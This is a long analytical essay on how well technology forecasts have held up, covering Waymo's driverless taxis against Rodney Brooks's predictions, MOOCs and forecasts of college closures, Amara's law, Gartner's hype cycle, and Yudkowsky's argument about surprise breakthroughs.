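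Removing the driver also saves less than it seems to. Staff have to clean and charge the cars, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Other staff advise the cars remotely. The state's data suggest this is much rarer than once every few miles, a rate Brooks reported as a belief. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 stops for remote help between July and September, about one every 200 miles, though that figure may leave out help given while a car is moving. He also found that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

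### The position in late 2026

Waymo opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its service to 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Access was gradual at first, but Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone could now book a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

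Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that September, or about 51,000 a day. This was its busiest month in the state so far, with 50% more rides than in September 2025. Its cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles over the quarter, counting any contact, however minor, which was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures.

Waymo's 51,000 rides a day in California were 5% of the million-a-day capacity planned in 2018, but that plan covered the whole country. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, listed the fleet by city, using figures that put it at 3,800 cars or more. At least 2,100 were in California, so each car there gave about 24 rides a day. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be around 90,000 rides a day, or 9% of the planned capacity. Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides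 a month is higher, but it assumes 1.4 million from the San Francisco area alone, which is more than the whole state averaged in July and August.

Waymo planned to have 20,000 cars making 50 trips a day each, but it has about a fifth as many cars, and each makes about half as many trips. It will never receive all the Jaguars it originally ordered, because it had stopped taking new ones by May 2025. At that time it had about 1,500, with another 2,000 still to be fitted out in Arizona.

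Tesla is much further behind its promises. It began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. That October Musk said there would be 500 in the city by the end of the year, and in November he lowered the figure to about 60. Brooks wrote in August, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), that Tesla's taxis all still had a person in a front seat or in a following car. Brooks is a severe critic of Tesla, but even a generous scorer would find the service far short of a million cars.

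The companies closest to Waymo in size are Chinese. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about 2.7 million for Waymo in California. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

### How Brooks's forecasts turned out

Brooks made his forecasts to counter the promises in the first table. He mostly predicted that something would not happen before a given date. He reasoned that putting a technology into wide use takes much longer than demonstrating it, even when there are no technical obstacles. With cars, researchers had spent thirty years on the driving and hardly any time on how a driverless taxi would pick people up, drop them off or deal with the police.

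| Forecast of January 2018 | Not before | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane on a public freeway for driverless cars only | 2021 | No sign of one | Right, but he had expected it to come |
| First driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2022 | Cruise charged for night rides in San Francisco from 2022 | Right |
| Driverless parcel delivery in part of a major city | 2023 | Amazon abandoned its project in 2022 | Right |
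| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (but by 2031) | No city has plans to | First date safe, second doubtful |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities in September 2026 | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis that go from any point to any other in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | Eight years too slow |

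Brooks's later scorecards list 2021 as his forecast for the first taxi service, but his original post has 2022. He dismissed Waymo's earlier service near Phoenix, but a scorer who accepted it as a service in a major city would mark that forecast wrong.

Brooks disputes that he was simply wrong about 2032. He grants that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like the one he described, but says that companies had promised cars that needed no human help. That is a reasonable complaint about the companies but a weaker defence of his own forecast, which he had explained in 2018 as "what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today". A passenger can now take such a trip. He had allowed at least 14 years for it, and it took about six and a half, a delay ratio of less than 0.5.

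The form of Brooks's forecasts also helps him, since most can fail only if an event comes early. He admits that he was too optimistic overall, and he counts his forecast of a freeway lane for driverless cars as an error even though it was correct as worded. He had imagined that cities would set aside lanes and districts for these cars. Instead, the companies developed cars that could drive on ordinary streets among human drivers, which was harder but required no rebuilding.

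### Is growth now ahead of the sceptics?

Since 2023, sceptics have sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. In January of that year, Brooks wrote that progress would be even slower than he had thought in 2018, and that Cruise was decades away from making a profit. Waymo opened in San Francisco 18 months later. In August 2026, he expected Waymo to expand from five cities to ten by the end of the year, and it was in 14 within weeks.

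He has already declared his 50-city forecast safe, because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to beat it. Starting from 14 cities, Waymo would need to grow about three and a half times, which still looks unlikely. The count could be disputed, though, because the 100 biggest American cities include suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler in the Phoenix area. A scorer who counts each municipality separately will reach 50 sooner than one who counts metropolitan areas.

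Ride numbers give less support to the idea of runaway growth. Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in California between July and September than in the previous quarter. This was partly because it stopped using freeways in May after a series of safety incidents and only began to return at the end of July. September's weekly rate was 8% above April's. Brooks expects the amount of human help to determine whether robotaxis become profitable, and remote help per mile did not change between the two quarters.

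If Waymo's nationwide rides grow by 50% a year from about 90,000 a day, they will reach a million a day in 2032, or in early 2030 if they double every year. The 2018 plan implied capacity for a million rides a day by the end of 2021, so its delay ratio would be between 3 and 4.

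## Why did free online courses not replace universities?

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is a university-style course on the internet that anyone can join. In the early years, these courses were usually free. Students watch video lectures and do exercises that software marks, so a professor can teach 100,000 people with little more work than it takes to teach 1,000. The term dates from 2008, when Stephen Downes and George Siemens let the public join a Canadian university course online.

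Free online courses became famous in late 2011, when Sebastian Thrun, an early leader of Google's driverless car project, put his Stanford course on artificial intelligence online. It attracted 160,000 registrants, according to the National Association of Scholars' *MOOC Course Correction*. Thrun then founded Udacity to offer more courses like it. Two other Stanford computer scientists, Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller, launched Coursera in 2012, and Harvard and MIT created edX that May. Registrations for the Harvard and MIT courses rose about sixfold, from roughly 350,000 in the year to May 2013 to 2.1 million the following year, according to data in *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019).

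Unlike driverless cars, MOOCs had all the technology they needed from the beginning. The videos and automatic marking worked, and sign-ups grew very quickly. The mistaken forecasts were about how MOOCs would affect universities.

### Forecasts of closures

*Wired* described Thrun's plans in *The Stanford Education Experiment Could Change Higher Learning Forever* (2012). Udacity would offer free eight-week courses, first in computer science and later in subjects such as engineering and physics. Thrun also told the magazine that only ten higher education institutions would be left in fifty years.

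Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School was known for his theory of disruptive innovation, in which cheap, initially inferior products improve until they displace established ones. He expected online education to draw students away from campuses because it cost them less. His forecast exists in several versions. Econlib quotes an account of his 2011 book with Henry Eyring, in which as many as half of America's nonprofit private colleges would close within 10 to 15 years. Horn (2018), his co-author on a 2013 article, recalled in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* that the article had made a "more measured prediction" about the weakest quarter of colleges. By 2017, CNBC was reporting a forecast that half of all American colleges would go bankrupt, according to Legal Insurrection's *Harvard Prof* (2017).

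| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrun: ten institutions left | 2012 | 2062 | Too early to score |
| Christensen and Eyring: up to half of nonprofit private colleges close | 2011 | 2021–26 | Failed |
| Christensen and Horn: bottom 25% of every tier close or merge | 2013 | 2023–28 | Open, but unlikely |
| Christensen: half of all colleges bankrupt | 2017 | 2027–32 | Open, but very unlikely |

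None of these forecasts was short-range, since even Christensen allowed at least ten years. The companies' shorter-term expectations have to be inferred from their business plans. Koller called Coursera's plan a "blue ocean strategy", which meant seeking new customers among people without access to higher education instead of competing for existing students. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found that neither Coursera nor any other provider had succeeded at this by 2018. A delay ratio can't be calculated for the plan because it had no deadline.

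The 2011 forecast was about nonprofit colleges. The United States has well over 1,000 of them, and far fewer than half have closed. ListEdTech counted 364 closures of four-year institutions from 2013 to 2016, compared with a total of 3,122 institutions in 2014. But 239 of those closures came in 2016, the year that ITT Technical Institute, a for-profit chain with more than 100 campuses, collapsed after the federal government restricted its access to student aid. Closures of for-profit colleges aren't evidence for the forecast.

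A college can also close for reasons unrelated to online courses. Mark Zupan, a university president who disputed Christensen's forecast, listed demographic change, state funding and online learning among the pressures on universities like his. If half of America's colleges go bankrupt by 2032, mainly because of a shortage of 18-year-olds, anyone scoring the forecast will have to decide whether Christensen was right.

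### The San Jose State pilot

In spring 2013, San Jose State University in California offered three entry-level courses for credit through Udacity, which charged $150 for each. *Preliminary Summary SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project* (Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues, 2013) covers the results of 213 students, excluding those who withdrew. Only 33% earned the C grade they needed to pass. The university suspended the project that July (Los Angeles Times, *San Jose State suspends collaboration with online provider*, 2013).

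The table compares the university's own students in the spring courses with those in ordinary classes. The last column gives pass rates for everyone in a second round that summer. Those rates come from *SJSU Plus* (Junn, 2013), an update by the university's provost.

| Course | Online, spring 2013 | Ordinary classes | Online, summer 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 30% | 34–54% (students repeating it, 2004–09) | 30% |
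| College algebra | 50% | 76% (spring 2013) | 73% |
| Elementary statistics | 54% | 75% (spring 2013) | 83% |

The spring pilot was a hard test. Every San Jose State student in the remedial course had already failed it once, and about a fifth of all the participants came from a high school that served poor families. Only 16 of the university's own students took college algebra, so the 50% in the table represents eight people. The pilot also did not assign students at random. Still, cheap online courses were supposed to help students like these.

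Effort predicted success better than anything else the researchers measured, including age, sex and use of the online support services. Of the students who submitted fewer problem sets than the median, 10% passed, compared with 56% of the rest. Students who were already struggling may have stopped submitting work, so the difference doesn't prove that doing more exercises would have helped them pass.

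Different students took the courses in the summer, which makes the apparent recovery in results hard to interpret. The spring group had included many high school pupils and people repeating a course they had failed. In the summer only 15% were still in high school, and most of the others seem to have had some college education already. e-Literate, a blog on educational technology, suggested that the change in students might be "the real story". The dropout rate also rose, from 17% in the spring to 40% in the summer. If the summer pass rates leave out those who withdrew, as the spring ones do, they make the courses look considerably more successful than they were.

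The university had better results when it used online material inside an ordinary course. In an electrical engineering class on campus, 91% of students passed when edX material was added, compared with as few as 55% without it, according to College Insurrection's *Online Education Inceases Pass Rates at California School* (2013). These students still had a teacher, classmates and a timetable, though this wasn't a randomised trial either.

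### Six years of Harvard and MIT courses

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente had far more data, covering every MOOC that Harvard and MIT ran on edX from 2012 to May 2018. The 261 courses ran 565 times in total and drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people. For 52% of registrations, the person never opened the course.

Few learners came back for another course. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% took another the following year. In the largest group, the 1.1 million people who joined in 2015–16, 12% returned, and each later group was about half that size. A university that keeps a student for four years can spread the cost of recruiting them over that time, but a MOOC provider had to keep finding new people.

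Most of the growth in participation was in the world's most affluent countries, though the researchers' own tables don't support their claim that it was concentrated there "almost entirely". Countries that the United Nations rates as having very high human development accounted for 62% of the growth in registrations between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16, and for 75% of the growth in certificates. These countries have about a fifth of the world's people. Countries in the lowest category never accounted for more than 4% of a year's registrations.

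### Is completion the wrong measure?

Defenders of MOOCs argue that a low completion rate does not mean a course has failed, since someone may join a statistics course to learn about one technique and leave satisfied. Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Distance Education*, noted that earlier research had found that learners took very different paths through MOOCs, though some scholars doubted that so much freedom was good for students.

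The Harvard and MIT data allow a partial test, because some learners stated their intentions in a survey and others paid to work towards a verified certificate. The percentages below are the shares of learners who passed.

| Learners | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened the course | 5.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Those who said they intended to finish | 11.5% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
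| Those who paid | 44.2% | 49.7% | 46.0% |

The objection is partly right, because the overall completion rate greatly understates how well MOOCs served people who wanted to finish, and it can't measure what the others learned. But about 85% of those who intended to finish in 2017–18 did not, and more than half of those who had paid did not finish either. Someone who wants one lecture on regression may be satisfied but was never going to replace a degree with it, so completion is a reasonable measure for a forecast about the survival of universities.

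### What the companies became

Thrun changed his approach within two years. In November 2013 he told the magazine *Fast Company* that Udacity had "a lousy product", and the company moved towards paid vocational training. By 2015 it was selling a "nanodegree" in programming for Android phones at $200 a month, according to MIT Technology Review's *Uber for Education* (2015). The consulting firm Accenture bought Udacity in 2024.

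Coursera and edX also began to charge for material that had been free, and all three companies helped universities sell online master's degrees. Udacity did this first, with Georgia Tech in 2013, and edX followed in October 2018. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente cited a $21,000 degree in accounting from Indiana and a $22,000 MBA from Illinois. Such degrees cost a half or a quarter as much as a typical American online equivalent, mostly because they used larger classes and more automatic marking.

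The pandemic brought a second surge in enrollment. Coursera had fewer than 50 million registered learners at the end of 2019 and about 77 million a year later. In 2021, 2U, which ran online degrees for universities, paid $800 million for edX. 2U filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024 with heavy debts, although edX kept operating.

On 11 May 2026, Coursera completed its merger with Udemy, a marketplace where independent instructors sell courses. The all-share deal valued the combined company at $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026). In its announcement, Coursera reported 290 million learners and more than $1.5 billion in combined revenue for 2025.

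Most of those learners pay nothing. *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports just over 1.6 million paid subscribers at the end of September, about one for every 180 registered learners. Revenue for the quarter was $377 million, about 3% lower than a year earlier if Udemy is included in both periods. Companies and other organisations now bring in more than individuals, $201 million compared with $176 million. In November Coursera announced it would cut about 10% of its staff, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026).

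By 2026, one MOOC company had hundreds of millions of registered users, a number that would have sounded wild as a forecast in 2012. The company had not displaced universities, and its largest customers were employers training their staff.

### What students were paying for

Students were paying universities for lectures, but also for a degree that employers recognised and for the deadlines and help that got them through it. Forecasters had treated universities as suppliers of lectures. Free lectures by famous professors should have ruined universities if lectures were their main product, but lectures were already cheap. MIT had been putting its course materials online free since 2002, and anyone could borrow a textbook from a library.

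The edX figures offer some evidence that learners valued certificates. Until late 2015, edX gave a free basic certificate to learners who passed a course. It then stopped, though the lectures remained available. Among people who did not pay, the share who passed fell from 4.9% in 2014–15 to 1.0% in 2017–18, while the number who paid hardly changed after 2015–16. Other changes in the courses and their students may explain part of the fall.

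The economist Bryan Caplan argues that employers value a degree largely as a signal that its holder is intelligent, hard-working and willing to conform. On that view, better videos can't fix the problem that anyone can enrol in a free course and few employers know what a pass is worth. Others put more weight on personal contact. Busteed, in *The Real Disruptive Innovation in Education*, used Gallup's surveys to argue that support and mentoring at college help graduates in their careers. He thought Christensen's forecast might come true, but not necessarily for Christensen's reasons.

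These explanations are compatible, and they fit the MOOC format's most successful case, Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science. The degree cost about $7,000 and attracted thousands of students. Like the free courses, it used recorded lectures and automatic marking, but Georgia Tech selected the students, employed people to help them and put its name on the degree.

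## Do the errors follow a pattern?

Forecasters expected too much of driverless cars and free online courses, and too little of mobile phones. Amara's law seems to cover both kinds of error because it allows for overestimates in the short run and underestimates in the long run, but this also makes it hard to test.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his remark to 1978, but its origin is unclear. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* reports that Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, thought it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo added that Amara considered it a rule of thumb and was uncomfortable having a law named after him. A similar idea was already circulating in 1965, when the computer scientist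 J.C.R. Licklider quoted "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

Ridley puts the boundary much later. He thinks we expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years, too little in its first 20, and about the right amount at 15. A five-year forecast should therefore be too low according to Licklider's maxim and too high according to Ridley's version. Amara's own wording doesn't specify a number of years, so a defender can explain almost any error by changing when the short run ends.

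If the short run means up to five years, Amara's law fails when forecasts over that period are too low about as often as too high. Fye and colleagues found roughly that balance among published forecasts, though their count may have left out events that never happened. Gartner's 2011 forecast of smartphone sales in 2015 was about a fifth too low. Extending the trend in genome sequencing costs from 2007 would also have been too pessimistic, giving a cost five years later nearly 130 times the actual one. Sales and costs may not count as "effects", but without them the law would cover only forecasts of impact, which are the hardest to score.

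One of Ridley's own examples fits the law badly. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Ridley presents this as a mistake people make after the early excitement has faded. But Krugman was writing during the dot-com boom, two years before share prices peaked, and his forecast covered only seven years. He underestimated the internet at a stage when, according to the law, people overestimate new technologies.

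The law's claim about the long run also fails in some cases. Fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" in 1967 had arrived by 2000, and the Picturephone had not replaced other means of communication by the end of the century. Some early claims were so extreme that no amount of progress could make them underestimates. President Clinton, for example, said in 2000 that our grandchildren might know cancer only as a constellation.

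Ridley also used the law to forecast the progress of driverless cars. Writing soon after the Go-playing program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players, he said he could almost guarantee many disappointed reports about the cars ten years later. He expected them to start "popping up everywhere" ten years after that. The disappointment came early, with Argo's closure in 2022 and Cruise's suspension in 2023, and Waymo was already spreading across American cities by 2026. He seems to have predicted the order of events correctly but dated them too late.

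### The hype cycle

Gartner's hype cycle adds detail to the same idea. The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before companies can use it. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted Fosdick's graph in 1995. On her curve, a breakthrough attracts attention and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early projects disappoint. Expectations recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as companies learn what the technology is good for, and level off on a "plateau of productivity" as the technology becomes mainstream.

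Gartner places technologies on the Hype Cycle based partly on share prices, media mentions and enquiries from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told the newspaper that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years, so it would take decades to show that a technology in the trough was never going to recover. Gerard and one of his readers also point out that the curve appears to measure publicity before the trough and successful use after it, which leaves no place on the right-hand side for a technology that fails.

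Academic tests have been unfavourable. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and electricity generation from gasified coal, they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and proposed a mathematical model for calculating each technology's position on the curve. Three technologies from one industry are a small test of a general curve, but Gartner's lack of a stated formula affects its charts for every industry.

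In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology records and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested that researchers could still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), Michael Mullany, an investor with twenty years in the technology industry, traced what became of the technologies on the charts. Those on the first chart, from 1995, had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it. Emergent computing disappeared from view. Speech recognition looked almost ready but took decades longer to mature. Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the curve, and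 that people believe it does because they remember the successes and unconsciously recall past predictions as better than they were. Some important technologies had no visible peak. Gerard notes that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment.

In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work with an analysis of Gartner's data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If the four in ten that do are the same fifth that reach widespread use, only about half of all the technologies ever entered the trough.

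These figures suggest that a disappointing technology said to be in the trough has roughly a 40% chance of recovering, and possibly less, because Gartner had already selected technologies that attracted attention. Gerard complains that promoters of blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, used the curve to present failure as a stage on the way to success. The 60% that never recover also count against Amara's law, because early enthusiasts overestimated the long-run effects of those technologies too.

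Generative AI shows how hard it can be to place a technology at one point on the hype cycle, because companies and consumers were at different stages with it. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* placed it in the trough that follows the peak. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported that many bosses were growing disillusioned with their slow progress, but also that about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, twice as many as that February.

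Gartner's charts also include estimates of how long each technology will take to become mainstream, which are easier to test than the shape of the curve. In 2015 the firm put driverless cars five to ten years away, and a year later it changed this to more than ten, according to Analytics India Magazine. The first estimate was too early, but the second has held up well.

### Capability, adoption and impact compared

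Another view is that capability forecasts have smaller errors or predict advances too late, while adoption and impact forecasts predict changes too early wherever equipment, regulators or institutions have to change. *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post based on wide reading of old predictions, reaches a similar view. It judges that past futurists were fairly accurate about what would become technically possible, though often too optimistic about when, and that they showed little ability to foresee social consequences or which working prototypes would sell. The post describes this as an impression and calls for a systematic survey. Wise's older comparison of American predictions also suggests this pattern.

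In the table, "too fast" means that forecasters expected something sooner, or on a larger scale, than it happened. "Too slow" means the reverse.

| Technology | Capability forecasts | Adoption forecasts | Impact forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Too slow on what people could do online, too fast on satellite access | About right on users; too slow, then too fast, on online sales | Too fast on better-run institutions |
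| Mobile phones | Too slow on handsets, in one poorly documented case | Too slow on total demand, too fast on Windows Phone | None scored |
| Genome sequencing | About right on the first genome; too slow on costs just after 2007 | Too fast on prescribing by genes | Too fast on common diseases |
| Driverless cars | Mostly too fast; Brooks too slow on San Francisco | Too fast on fleet sizes | Too fast on the end of car ownership |
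| Online courses | None scored, as the technology already worked | None with a date | Too fast on college closures |

The impact column is the most consistent, but most of those forecasts were for nine or more years ahead, so they are weak evidence about short-range forecasts. Two exceptions are Krugman's forecast about the internet and experts' surprise at having underestimated how far online polarisation would spread.

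Driverless cars are the main exception among capability forecasts. Companies were wrong about both what their cars would be able to do and how many people would use them. The engineers had promised cars that were safe without a driver, and until about 2020 they didn't have one that they would let the public ride in. The early test drives therefore don't count as the promised capability, and the taxi service that followed wasn't just its adoption.

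Mobile phones are a more serious exception to the pattern. They needed radio masts, licences from regulators and new handsets, yet demand far exceeded the forecast attributed to McKinsey. But buyers did not have to wait for everyone else to change, because a mobile phone could call any ordinary telephone, whereas a Picturephone could make video calls only to another Picturephone. Smartphones could likewise use existing websites and networks.

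The need for physical equipment may therefore matter less than how many other people must act before the first customer benefits. A genetic test is of little use until a doctor knows what to do with the result, as is a certificate from a free course until employers recognise it. This explanation fits the five cases better, but it was devised after the outcomes were known. It also can't explain the forecasts for Windows Phone, which depended mostly on which of several similar products people would choose.

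### Why forecasts come out too fast

People who need investors, customers or staff have a reason to announce early dates, as in the case of cultured meat. Gartner had no cars to sell in 2016, and its estimate was much more cautious than Ford's or Lyft's. But it had no phones to sell either, and it still overestimated Windows Phone tenfold. Self-interest also doesn't explain why people made the same mistakes with their own money, as buyers of internet shares did in early 2000.

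Even an honest forecaster can go wrong by thinking about each part of a project separately. Suppose a driverless taxi service needs five things by a certain date: software, vehicles, a permit, a depot and trained staff. If each has an 80% chance of being ready and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are ready is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A manager who hears that every team will probably be on time may well promise a launch that has only a one-in-three chance of happening on schedule. For the launch to have an 80% chance, each team would need about a 96% chance of finishing on time.

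Real delays are seldom independent. A shortage of money may hold up all five parts together, and a well-run company may finish them all on time, so the chance is usually higher than 33%. It could be as high as 80% if the parts always succeeded or failed together. Finishing the software early can also make up for a late permit if one step follows the other, but not if they run side by side, because then the slowest part sets the date.

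The same arithmetic makes a forecast about a whole industry safer than one about a single company. If five companies each have an independent 33% chance of launching by the date, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. An engineer who knows only one of the projects could reasonably be pessimistic about it and still be surprised when a rival launches on time.

Forecasters also leave out what economists call complements, the things a technology needs but its inventors do not supply. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein gives the example of digital music. MP3 compression made music files small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But digital music still lacked suitable licences, a convenient way to pay and agreement between record companies. A later format, AAC, came with standard licensing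 terms and a single place to pay patent fees, which helped Apple build the iPod and its iTunes shop. Streaming services came after that.

Greenstein thinks forecasts are too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later for the same reason. Designers concentrate on the technology and overlook the purchasing rules, incompatible systems and settled habits that slow its use. Later they underestimate what happens once thousands of companies have found ways around those obstacles and copied one another. He gives the example of VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists most liked its coloured overlays, because they could show them to patients who were reluctant to have a filling, so a forecast based on the software's accuracy would have missed its main selling point.

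In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks explains the delays by separating four processes that people tend to confuse. The first is research, which takes ten to twenty years to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration. The second is publicity, which can then build up within months. He noticed that AI agents went from being absent from the AI adverts on San Francisco's buses to featuring in nearly all of them in about a year. The third is mass use, which takes around twenty years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. The fourth is reshaping the economy, which takes over fifty years of large-scale use. People go wrong when they see a demonstration, hear the publicity and assume that mass use will come just as quickly.

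His software example is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991. Computer science students knew of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Other products have spread much faster than his scheme allows. Manufacturers were selling more than a billion smartphones a year within eight years of the iPhone's release, though earlier smartphones had existed since the 1990s. ChatGPT reached its 800 million weekly users within about three years of its release in November 2022. People could try it on phones and computers they already owned, without asking an employer. Brooks's twenty years may still be a fair guide for companies that have to reorganise their work around a new tool. Gartner reports that companies' concerns about generative AI have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

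### Why forecasts come out too slow

Compounding growth is easy to underestimate because people tend to picture steady additions. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, and an enthusiastic forecaster expects it to gain 10,000 more every year. The table compares this forecast with two possible outcomes.

| Years from now | Forecast | Users double every year | Users double every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
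| 1 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 51,000 | 32,000 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 101,000 | 1,024,000 | 32,000 |
| 15 | 151,000 | 32.8 million | 181,000 |

Whether users double every year or every two years, the forecast is too high at first and too low later, as Amara's law predicts. The switch comes after about six years in the first case and about 14 in the second. If users doubled every four months, it would come after little more than a year. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Licklider and Ridley could both be right about different technologies. They also suggest that Amara's law should be least reliable for the fastest-growing technologies, because their short run may be over within a year or two.

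Forecasts that assume growth will keep compounding can be too high when growth slows, as it did with internet traffic and online sales. Forecasters need to know how long the growth will last as well as how fast it is now.

### Can insiders miss an event two years away?

Most of these explanations concern the spread of a technology after it works. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a research institute on the risks of AI, argued that even the people about to make a technology work may not see it coming. He wrote that major developments often still look decades away five years before they arrive, even to leading scientists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

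His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought no event before AGI would do the same, because experts could always argue about what it meant.

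He also argued that experts' own experience misleads them about timing, because the most advanced project determines when a breakthrough happens and most experts don't know everything that project knows. Experts also judge difficulty by their present tools, although a graduate student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. He thought that many AI researchers had a social incentive to sound cautious, too. If he is right, wanting to look sensible to colleagues can make forecasts too late, just as wanting to attract investors can make them too early.

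His historical examples vary in strength:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Powered flight is fifty years away | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
| Enrico Fermi, 1939 | 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium is impossible | He ran the first one in 1942 |
| Ernest Rutherford, 1933 | Energy from splitting atoms is "moonshine" | The same reactor, nine years later |

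Wright's forecast is the clearest case, with a delay ratio of 0.04. He recalled it in a 1908 speech as a private remark to his brother after a disappointing season with their gliders, so it may have expressed his mood more than a considered estimate. Others were more hopeful. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was building a powered aircraft at the time with money from the War Department. It crashed twice in late 1903, shortly before the Wrights succeeded.

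Fermi's forecast left a 10% chance that he was wrong, so this one miss does not show that he was badly calibrated. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only in December 1938, so nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction or measured steady progress towards one. The physicist Leo Szilard had patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934 and took it very seriously. Yudkowsky also recalled a later forecast, made two years before the reactor, in which Fermi put useful nuclear energy fifty years away. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost the source, so that forecast shouldn't count. Rutherford gave no date and was describing the methods of 1933, which split atoms by firing particles at them and used far more energy than they released.

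These examples show that an insider can be badly wrong about an event two or three years away. They can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them as cases where insiders were wrong. He accepted that many people had said flight was decades away when it really was. His point was that the forecast sounds the same whether the technology is decades away or about to arrive, so it tells us little. Japan's survey experts, who did not expect Dolly the sheep, are a similar case from outside his list.

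One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that such surprises need not mean that anyone forecast badly. An event with a 5% chance each year, like rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die, takes 20 years on average, and a good forecaster would still give that estimate a year before it happened. The same forecaster would also give it about a 10% chance of happening within two years. A forecast that gives only a single date leaves out that chance, and people who hear "twenty years" may wrongly conclude that nothing will happen soon.

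At a conference where well-known AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%.

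Within months a system had reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky expected the panellist to be getting nervous. The forecast that no system would pass 80% within two years seems to have held, but only narrowly, because language models passed that mark during 2019. It was a good short-range forecast but would have been a poor guide to the following year. The other forecast, about a robot, was safer, which fits the pattern of slower progress with physical tasks, though two answers are very little evidence.

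Yudkowsky's argument applies best to capability forecasts about a single feat, especially one that a small or secretive group could achieve. Fermi's team built a reactor in a squash court without needing customers, and most of the world knew nothing about nuclear weapons until one destroyed Hiroshima. The argument applies much less to adoption, which is much less likely to come as a sudden surprise because a company can't secretly put driverless taxis in 50 cities.

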